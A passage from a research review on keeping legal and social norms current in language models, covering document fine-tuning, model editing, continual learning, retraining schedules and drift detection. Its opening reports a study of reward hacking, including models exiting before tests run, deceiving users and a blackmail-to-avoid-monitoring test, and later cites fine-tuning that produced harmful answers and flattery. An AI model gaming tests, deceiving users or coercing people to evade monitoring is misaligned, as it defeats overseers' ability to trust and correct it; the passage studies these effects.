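Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested document fine-tuning on something closer to a norm. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Earlier research found that models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could teach the same norm in advance.

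Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way to expose flaws in software. As intended, the model then approved of reward hacking when asked directly and in related tasks, defended that view in debates, and rated examples of its own hacking more favourably.

The researchers then trained the model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, until it hacked nearly every time. They scored its general misbehaviour by averaging ten measures, including a test in which it could blackmail someone to avoid monitoring. If the model had come to link hacking with good conduct, learning to hack should not have made its general behaviour worse.

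The model trained on the documents became worse than models that had not been trained on them. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse, while five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the prompt included the instruction during training, the scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents had changed what the model expressed but had not overridden an older association between hacking and bad character.

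However, documents could create a new association. In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences. When the model trained on these documents later learned to hack, it also began to give reasons based on consequences much more often, unlike the original model after the same training in hacking.

This evidence comes from one model and one set of problems, and reward hacking may be unusually closely linked to ideas of misconduct. The documents may have strengthened that existing link by discussing hacking so much. The model also misbehaved more on one of the ten measures before it learned to hack, although the main result held without that measure. Finally, 200 million tokens is tiny compared with a pretraining collection.

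Without further training, most of the model's verdicts reflected the new norm. But developers usually train deployed models further, and standard tests would not have revealed what that training would bring out.

Arden's change may be easier to write into the weights than Belmar's because it adds to what the model has learned rather than overriding it. The rule that requests refused without explanation after 1 January 2026 count as granted can sit beside the older rule, as long as the training documents always attach the date. It resembles the events after the training cutoff that Slocum and colleagues implanted successfully. Belmar's change requires weakening a link between running a business and deciding where people work, which decades of text have reinforced. No experiment has yet compared two legal norms in this way.

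### Documents combined with examples

Documents may work better as preparation for other training than on their own. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were meant to follow, then fine-tuned the models on examples. Two models fine-tuned on identical examples adopted different values, depending on the documents they were trained on first. For Belmar, this suggests training the model on documents that explain the 2024 ruling before training it on decided cases, so that it generalises correctly from the cases.

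Other results are less favourable to training on documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined how training on documents about AI behaviour affects a model's own conduct. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, conduct improved in situations close to those in the documents, but the improvements vanished in more realistic situations or after further training on reasoning.

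Training a model on cases may generalize further. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields outside the training and under adversarial pressure. However, they were teaching broad traits such as honesty, which most training text already praises. Teaching a model that one reason for refusing home working no longer holds is a narrower task, and much of the training text contradicts that lesson.

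### Effects on other norms

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for effects well beyond the edited case. They collected 1,001 moral scenarios and edited either what a model would do in one of them or how it judged an act. ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning were highly effective in the edited scenario. A single edit could also raise or lower the model's accuracy on moral questions in other scenarios, depending on the direction of the edit.

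Huang and colleagues present this as a way to improve or corrupt a model's morals broadly, but that breadth is a risk for a developer who wants to update only one norm. *CounterMoral* found only tiny changes in neighbouring prompts, which does not necessarily conflict with this finding because the two studies measured different things. Ripa and Davies compared the probabilities of single words, a test they describe as limited, while Huang and colleagues compared verdicts. A model can change many verdicts without making an unusual word much more likely.

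Neither study distinguishes unintended damage from changes that should follow from the edit. When an edit in *CounterMoral* redescribes stealing from a shop, any change in the model's answer to a neighbouring prompt about embezzlement counts against the editing method. But a society that came to see shoplifting as social rebellion might also change its view of embezzlement. An evaluator therefore needs one list of related answers that should change and another of those that should not. A lawyer can write both lists for a statute, but people may disagree about which answers belong on each list for a standard like Belmar's.

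Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model bring up the new topic too often. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents about Relyvrio, a drug for a nerve disease, and it then mentioned the drug when asked how the US drug regulator assesses treatments for rare conditions. They reduced these mentions by mixing in ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. The model still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than it had before fine-tuning. Training on fewer documents also helped, but the model learned the intended claim less well.

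Fine-tuning can also change a model's general conduct, which is a more serious side effect. Jose and Stastny cite a study by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Cases in which employers lose are very different from insecure code, but a model trained on hundreds of them could still learn to favour employees in general, so its developer should also test it on disputes that employers ought to win.

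### One edit for Arden, worked through

If the developer writes Arden's amendment into the weights, the model should apply the new rule to the clerk's 2026 refusal and her later dismissal, but not to refusals from 2019, to unpaid leave or to employers in Belmar.

A ROME edit that changes "lawful" to "unlawful" leaves out the amendment's rule that the request counts as granted. That rule would need a second edit, and the start date a third. If the date isn't part of the subject, the first edit could also make the model call the 2019 refusal unlawful. Even if all the edits succeed, they might not change the model's answer about the dismissal, because a question about absence has a different subject.

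SERAC moves the difficulty to the scope classifier, which must recognise that the amendment does not cover unpaid leave but does cover the dismissal, even if the user never mentions the refusal. IKE can include the dismissal among its demonstrations, but these take up space in every prompt.

For document fine-tuning, the developer first has to describe Arden after the amendment in enough detail to settle the amendment's consequences, such as whether a request that counts as granted changes the employment contract permanently, and whether an employer can later withdraw its consent by giving a good reason. If the statute doesn't answer such a question, the developer should write in the documents that the point is open instead of inventing a rule.

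The collection could then include an official notice, a staff handbook, a payroll guide and a tribunal's decision on an unexplained refusal. Some documents should apply the old rule to refusals from 2019, and others should explain why the amendment doesn't cover unpaid leave or employers in Belmar. Without these, training would give the model little information about the rule's limits. The developer should keep the clerk's dismissal out of the training documents so that it remains a fair test, and should ask the model about it again after a user has disputed the answer.

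Storing the result in a LoRA adapter would let the developer withdraw the adapter if the legislature repealed the amendment. But this would also remove the correct answers about refusals made while the amendment was in force, so it is usually better to respond to a repeal with a new set of documents that state when the amendment took effect and when it was repealed.

For Belmar, the developer could describe the 2024 ruling in the same way, but no description would be enough to decide the next case. The collection would need many decisions made since the ruling, including some that employers won, with the courts' reasons. Only a few such decisions may exist in the first years after an overruling. If a language model invented the rest, their outcomes would reflect a view of what is reasonable that it learned largely from text written before the ruling.

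## What do continual learning and periodic retraining update, and what do they lose?

Legislatures and courts change too many legal norms for a developer to edit them into a model one at a time. Continual learning, which updates a model in steps, and periodic retraining, which replaces it, can make predictions fit recent cases better across a whole field of law. But neither method records which norm replaced which, so a model can lose an old norm that still governs past conduct, or keep one that no longer applies.

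### Learning new law without losing the old

Suppose a developer trains a model every January on the judgments that Belmar's courts issued the year before. Training adjusts the weights to make those judgments more probable, but the same weights hold what the model learned from older ones. Nothing in the new batch trains the model to keep the older knowledge, so that knowledge fades, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. In law, forgetting leads to recency errors. For example, after the January 2025 update, the model might judge a refusal from March 2019 by the 2024 ruling.

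Santosh and Vuong (2025), in *LexTempus*, compare several remedies. One is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier text. In elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version of this, training minimises

error on the new text + k × (sum of Fᵢ × (wᵢ − oᵢ)² over all weights),

where oᵢ is the value of weight i before the update, wᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ estimates how much the model's earlier predictions depended on it, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight with F = 10 costs 100 times as much as moving one with F = 0.1 by the same amount. Another remedy, replay, mixes stored older documents into the new training. A developer can also freeze the existing weights and add new ones for the new material.

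Penalties and replay protect old knowledge whether or not it is still good law. If a hundred judgments applied Belmar's 2008 ruling, the penalty will probably protect the weights that encode it, and replaying a random sample of old judgments will keep training the model on it. But discarding old text can make a model less accurate. Santosh and Vuong trained one model on the older half of a court's judgments, another on the newer half, and a third on both. The model trained on the newer half predicted later judgments better than the one trained on the older half, but the model trained on both did best.

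The order of the training data may matter too. ChronosLex, a 2024 method by Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, trains legal classifiers on one period after another instead of on all years at once. Its premise is that even the words typical of a legal category change over time.

### Three periods of Ukrainian court decisions

Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested training in date order on 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions. Courts issued them before the war (2008–2013), after Russia annexed Crimea (2014–2021) and during the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). The models read the court's account of the facts and predicted whether the court had granted the claim, granted it in part or dismissed it.

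All four models were encoders, which turn text into numbers for a classifier and don't write answers. Two were the smaller and larger versions of XLM-R, a general multilingual model. The other two had the same design but had been pretrained on legal text. Ovcharov fine-tuned each model on one period and tested it on all three. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the smaller and then the larger XLM-R. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 100.

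| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 / 68.2 | 55.2 / 54.1 | 46.9 / 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 / 73.2 | 64.1 / 66.4 | 48.4 / 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 / 68.6 | 65.6 / 64.3 | 60.3 / 59.1 |

Ovcharov stresses that the larger model trained on pre-war cases lost 27.2 points when tested on wartime cases. Part of that loss is because wartime cases were harder for every model. The last column shows the effect of outdated training more fairly, since it compares models on the same test cases. There, the models trained on pre-war cases scored 13.4 and 18.1 points below those trained on wartime cases.

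The same comparison weakens Ovcharov's conclusion that legal pretraining makes models more robust to change. The two legal models lost only 11.2 and 12.2 points between pre-war and wartime cases, but they started from much lower scores. On wartime cases, their versions trained on pre-war decisions scored 18.4 and 14.2 points lower than those trained on wartime decisions, about the same gap as for XLM-R. Training first on Swiss judgments raised the smaller XLM-R's scores by 3 to 10 points in every period, but the drop between pre-war and wartime cases stayed at about 21 points.

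The XLM-R models trained on wartime decisions did slightly better on pre-war cases than those trained on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov attributes this, as in his earlier Ukrainian study, to the mix of old and new legislation in wartime decisions.

Ovcharov then trained models on all three periods in date order. The smaller XLM-R finished at 71.2 on pre-war cases and 59.7 on wartime cases, and the larger one at 71.9 and 60.6. When he reversed the order, their wartime scores fell by 14.3 and 12.2 points during training. He concludes that training in date order eliminates forgetting in general models and recommends it to practitioners.

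But a model that had seen only wartime decisions did nearly as well. The earlier training stages added 2 to 3 points on pre-war cases and changed scores on wartime cases by −0.6 to +1.5 points. Chance could explain these differences, as there were only two training runs in date order and one in reverse. The good scores on pre-war cases may therefore be due less to memory than to the similarity between pre-war and wartime cases. Even in date order, the larger legal model lost 5.6 points on pre-war cases.

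The scores are also uncertain. The paper reports two sets of results for models tested on their own period, and the two sets differ by up to 3.1 points. A simpler classifier based on word counts scored 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 on the three periods, far above any encoder. Ovcharov suggests that it picked up explicit phrases about the outcome, while the encoders read at most 512 tokens of each text. A classifier can use such phrases to score well without learning the norm that decided the case.

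The test also does not separate cases that depended on a rule that has since changed from the many that would have come out the same way in any year. A model could do well on pre-war cases overall and still get wrong the ones where the law has since changed. To show that the model had kept the old norm, an evaluator would need pairs of cases with the same facts but different dates and different correct outcomes.

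### Adding adapters as the law shifts

Santosh and Vuong's method, LexTempus, freezes a model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. It reads judgments in date order and predicts the text of each one before training on it. When its prediction error rises well above the recent average, LexTempus treats this as a sign that the law or its language has shifted. It then adds a copy of the latest adapter and trains only that copy from then on.

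To use the adapters, a router compares the text at hand with clusters of the texts that each adapter learned from. If dᵢ is the distance to the nearest cluster of adapter i, that adapter receives the weight

(1 ÷ dᵢ) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ dⱼ over all adapters).

If two adapters are at distances 1 and 3, the software merges them with weights of 75% and 25%.

The router weights adapters by similarity of content and ignores the as-of date. In Belmar, the payroll clerk's 2026 refusal closely resembles the payroll clerk's 2015 case, so the router might wrongly give most of the weight to an adapter trained while the 2008 ruling was still good law.

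Santosh and Vuong tested the method with the small GPT-2 model on 15,729 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 29,856 of the EU's Court of Justice. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 3 means that predicting the next token was, on average, as uncertain as choosing among three equally likely ones.

| Method (lower is better) | Human rights court | EU court |
|---|---|---|
| Plain further training | 3.22 | 5.28 |
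| Elastic weight consolidation | 2.60 | 5.14 |
| Replay of random older judgments | 2.52 | 4.77 |
| Replay favouring recent judgments | 2.45 | 4.63 |
| One adapter throughout | 2.53 | 4.72 |
| LexTempus | 2.46 | 4.65 |

Every remedy did better than plain further training. LexTempus nearly matched the best form of replay while training only 0.8% as many weights and storing no old judgments. But a single adapter produced most of the gain. Detecting shifts added very little. On the human rights judgments, adding adapters after a detected shift instead of at fixed intervals lowered perplexity from 2.50 to 2.48.

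The models also wrote the next paragraph in each of 750 newer human rights judgments. On a 100-point measure of factual agreement with the court's own paragraph, plain further training scored 41.5, LexTempus 65.3 and replay 69.5. This does not measure whether a model would decide the case correctly.

One example comes closer to testing the norm itself. In *L. v. Lithuania*, a case about the legal recognition of transgender people, the replay model relied on a 1990 judgment that left the matter largely to each state. LexTempus relied on the 2002 judgment in which the court abandoned that position. Santosh and Vuong argue that replay mixes old and new case law and so revives superseded precedents. This would be a serious flaw, especially since replay scored better on average, but they selected the example by hand. The judgment may also have been in the training collection, since the court decided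 the case in 2007.

LexTempus uses GPT-2 partly because the model had seen little law in pretraining, which made the effect of further training easier to isolate. For the same reason, GPT-2 is a poor guide to how a current assistant would decide a new case. LexTempus mainly tests text prediction, and ChronosLex and the Ukrainian study test classifiers, so there is still little evidence that continual learning changes open-ended judgment.

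### What full retraining replaces

A developer training a new model can replace the pretraining text, the example answers and preference data, and any written principles used in training. The pretraining text matters most for Arden because the model would learn the amendment from it.

Old preference data, like the old example answers that Bhatia and colleagues studied, can hold a model back. In the usual statistical model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

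1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the scores that training assigns to the two answers. Suppose a developer collected 60,000 comparisons in 2021, when 30% of people in Belmar preferred the answer that sided with the clerk. It added 20,000 in 2026, when 70% did. In the pooled data, 32,000 of 80,000 comparisons favour the clerk, or 40%, which gives her answer a score 0.41 below the employer's. The 2026 data alone would have put it 0.85 above. The model would therefore learn to side with the employer even though most people now disagree.

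The developer could give older comparisons less weight. If those from 2021 counted a quarter as much as new ones, the pooled share would rise to 53%, just enough to reverse the preference. But this would also reduce the weight of good evidence about norms that haven't changed. And the shift might come from hiring different people to make the comparisons rather than from a change in norms.

Liu and colleagues found that reversed preferences are fragile, so a new model that learns the current preference first may retain it better than an old model that has been corrected. They did not compare old and newly trained models in this way.

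Written principles, such as those in Anthropic's constitution, have a narrower role because they mostly govern the assistant's own conduct. Revising them changes the model's weights only when the company trains on the new version. That training could still teach the model a useful habit, such as checking the date of the events before applying a rule.

After retraining, edits and adapters made for the old weights generally don't fit the new model, so the developer has to make and test them again. Because retraining changes the whole model at once, answers can also shift on matters where no norm has changed.

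### How old the newest norm can be

Suppose a model's training data ends c months before its release and the developer replaces the model every T months. The newest norms it can have learned are c months old on release day and c + T months old just before its replacement. With c = 6 and T = 12, their age ranges from 6 to 18 months.

If such a model came out on 1 January 2026 and Arden's legislature had passed its amendment in November 2025, the model would lack the new rule for the entire first year the rule applied.

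Some recent schedules are much faster. Nicolaysen lists a cutoff of 30 June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) gives the model's release date as 22 September, so c was just under three months. Anthropic's published instructions for the previous version, Opus 5, date from 24 July, so T was about two months. At that pace, the newest norms a model had learned would be about three to five months old, though a company that stays on an older version keeps the older cutoff.

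### Why a later cutoff is not enough

A later cutoff adds recent text without removing older text. If a collection has equal amounts of text on a subject from each of 20 years, and the norm changed two years before the cutoff, 90% of that text predates the change. Extending the collection by a year lowers the share only to 86%. A model can still learn the new norm from the minority, especially if the text states dates clearly, but the collection contains far more examples of the old norm.

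The Indian contract-law audit, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested for this effect using 60 anonymised cases, ten in each of six areas. One area was a 2018 amendment on orders requiring a party to perform a contract. These orders had been at the court's discretion, but the amendment made them the normal remedy, with some exceptions. On the ten cases in this area, ChatGPT was right on 7, Perplexity on 6 and Meta AI on 5.

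Each system did worst on the amendment, but got only one fewer case right than on damages, an area meant to test settled law, where the scores were 8, 7 and 6. The audit suggests that older judgments outweigh the recent change because there are so many of them, and calls this "precedent overfitting". It acknowledges that it can't establish the cause because the testers saw only the systems' answers.

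Two errors that the audit describes fit this explanation poorly. The amended law requires 30 days' written notice before a party hires someone else to do the work and claims the cost, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period. Meta AI missed the Supreme Court's 2024 recall of its own 2022 ruling on whether the amendment covers earlier contracts. Neither system was applying the pre-2018 rule. Perplexity also searches the web, so its mistakes may come from the pages it found.

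A better test would compare two amendments from the same year with similar amounts of new commentary, one replacing a rule that courts had applied thousands of times and the other replacing a rule they had seldom used. If old text is the problem, models should do worse on the amendment that replaced the often-used rule.

*Hatevolution* makes a similar argument about hate speech, suggesting that models rely on older meanings of words such as "gammon", a kind of ham that became a political insult in Britain. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, yet its F1 score for recognising hateful Reddit posts fell from 0.76 for those from 2017 to 0.60 for those from 2022.

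GPT-4o's decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because a drop in the share of hateful posts in the sample could explain most of it. One small model in the study labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that this share fell from about half to under a third. When hateful posts are rarer, a larger share of the posts a model flags are false alarms, so its score drops even if it is no worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones.

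### Following a norm that keeps moving

A model can also lag behind gradual change even if its developer updates it regularly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, analyse a personal AI assistant that keeps an estimate of its user's values. They build on work by Kanwal and Tran (2026), who treat a person's preferences as something that develops over time instead of a fixed target. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate M from the user's current values V:

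M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t).

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. If V moves by v at every step, the gap between V and the estimate grows by v, and the update closes a fraction λ of it. The gap stops growing when λ × gap = v, so the estimate ends up v ÷ λ behind V.

The equation describes one user's assistant, but the same arithmetic applies to a developer who blends old and new evidence. Suppose the share of people in Belmar who object to flat refusals rises by 2 percentage points a year, and a yearly update closes a quarter of the gap between the model and the public. The lag approaches 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 points, or four years of change. If both start at 40%, after three years the public is at 46% and the model is at 41.4%. Updating twice a year with the same λ would halve the eventual lag to 4 points.

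After a sudden change, each update closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so a jump of 20 points leaves a gap of 20 × 0.75⁴ = 6.3 points after four updates. Blending old and new in this way can make sense for attitudes, but it doesn't work for Arden's amendment, because no valid rule lies halfway between "no reason needed" and "written reason required".

### How an assistant could slow its users down

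In the full model of Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant also influences its user. The user's values move towards the assistant's estimate with strength α and towards the norms of the surrounding society at rate w. For one user and a society that drifts steadily by v per step, the user's lag behind society is

v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w).

With their default settings (v = 0.002, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 0.08. It would be 0.04 without the assistant's influence and 0.24 if α were 0.5.

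In both cases with the assistant, the gap between it and the user is 0.02, because the gap depends only on v and λ. A user who judges the assistant by how well it matches their own views will notice no difference while both user and assistant fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They add that flattery would worsen the trap by making the assistant seem to agree with the user more than it does.

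They also simulated a sudden, large change in society's norms. A population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 remained far behind and kept using its assistants heavily, which they call value lock-in. But in the basic equations, a user always catches up eventually if society stops changing, so lock-in here means a long delay. At the default settings, the equations imply the slowest part of the gap takes about 46 steps to shrink by 63% when α is 0.1, and about 128 steps when α is 0.5.

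The delay can also affect society as a whole, because people help to make its norms. In an extended version of the model, society's norms move towards the average values of its members at rate κ, as well as drifting for outside reasons. The drift then slows to

outside drift ÷ (1 + (κ ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)).

If κ = w and the assistants have no influence, norms move at half the speed of the outside drift. With α = λ, they move at a third of the drift's speed. Such a loop could form in Belmar if courts look to what people find reasonable, people ask chatbots what is reasonable, and the chatbots have learned mostly from older text.

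Tomašev and colleagues derived all of this from a mathematical model and did not observe it in real users. Much of the result is built into the model, because its assistant can only pull the user towards past values. They cite experiments as evidence that AI can influence people, but in one of them, conversations with a chatbot moved people away from their earlier views, reducing their belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average.

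In the model, users also do worse the further they are from society's current norms, which makes those norms the best ones to hold. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim and that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. Someone who thinks employers should keep control over where people work may have good reasons to disagree with the majority.

One proposed remedy is an assistant that learns faster and exerts less influence when a user has fallen behind. But the assistant would need to know how far the user's values are from society's current norms, which is hard for a model with outdated training to measure. Fast updates could also make its estimates swing back and forth. In another extension, a central set of values pulled separate communities towards the same point, even without social pressure between them. Relying on one set of written principles for everyone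 risks the same effect.

### Detecting drift

A fixed test can hide that a model is out of date. If an evaluator wrote a test about Arden in 2025, the correct answer in its key is that employers need not give reasons. A model that never learns about the amendment keeps its perfect score in 2026, while an updated model loses marks.

*Hatevolution* checked whether fixed tests predict how well models handle changing language. It compared the rankings of 20 models on four standard hate speech tests with their rankings on dated posts from 2017 to 2022. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.15, but the uncertainty range for each included zero. The fixed tests therefore did not help identify the models that coped best with newer language, though the evidence is too weak to conclude that they favored the worst ones. In another test, the researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with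 a recently coined synonym. This should not affect whether a sentence is hateful, but six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time.

Judgments can also shift when no norm has changed. From mid-September to mid-October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to score the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms. These are judgments about policy, not about legal or social norms. They were mostly stable, but they shifted three times when the service behind a chatbot appeared to change:

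- Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different training cutoff on six days. On those days, it said more than twice as often that an action had no material effect and rated the reforms as less contested.
- When Mistral moved the account to a new interface, its average confidence in scoring the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the scores became milder. The main visible sign was a renamed option.
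- For five days, Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral answers. At one setting, the share of actions it scored as having no effect rose from 0.3% to 8%. Nothing in the interface showed a change, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

A shift in a model's default answer can look like a loss of skill. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, but half the test numbers were prime and the June version classified nearly every number as not prime. It also answered opinion surveys less often. A legal model that began finding against every employer would likewise score about 50% on a balanced test, so an evaluator should check which way the errors go.

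To separate intended from unintended changes, a developer could test the old and new versions on the same cases, covering both changed and unchanged norms. Each version should be run several times, because answers vary by chance. In Vasilyev's study, two runs of the same chatbot on the same day disagreed on whether an action was good or bad in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini. If verdicts on unchanged norms flip much more often than that between versions, the update has probably had unintended effects. Users of a chat interface usually can't run this comparison, because they don't control which version answers them. Vasilyev advises them to check an important judgment with more than one chatbot and on more than one day.
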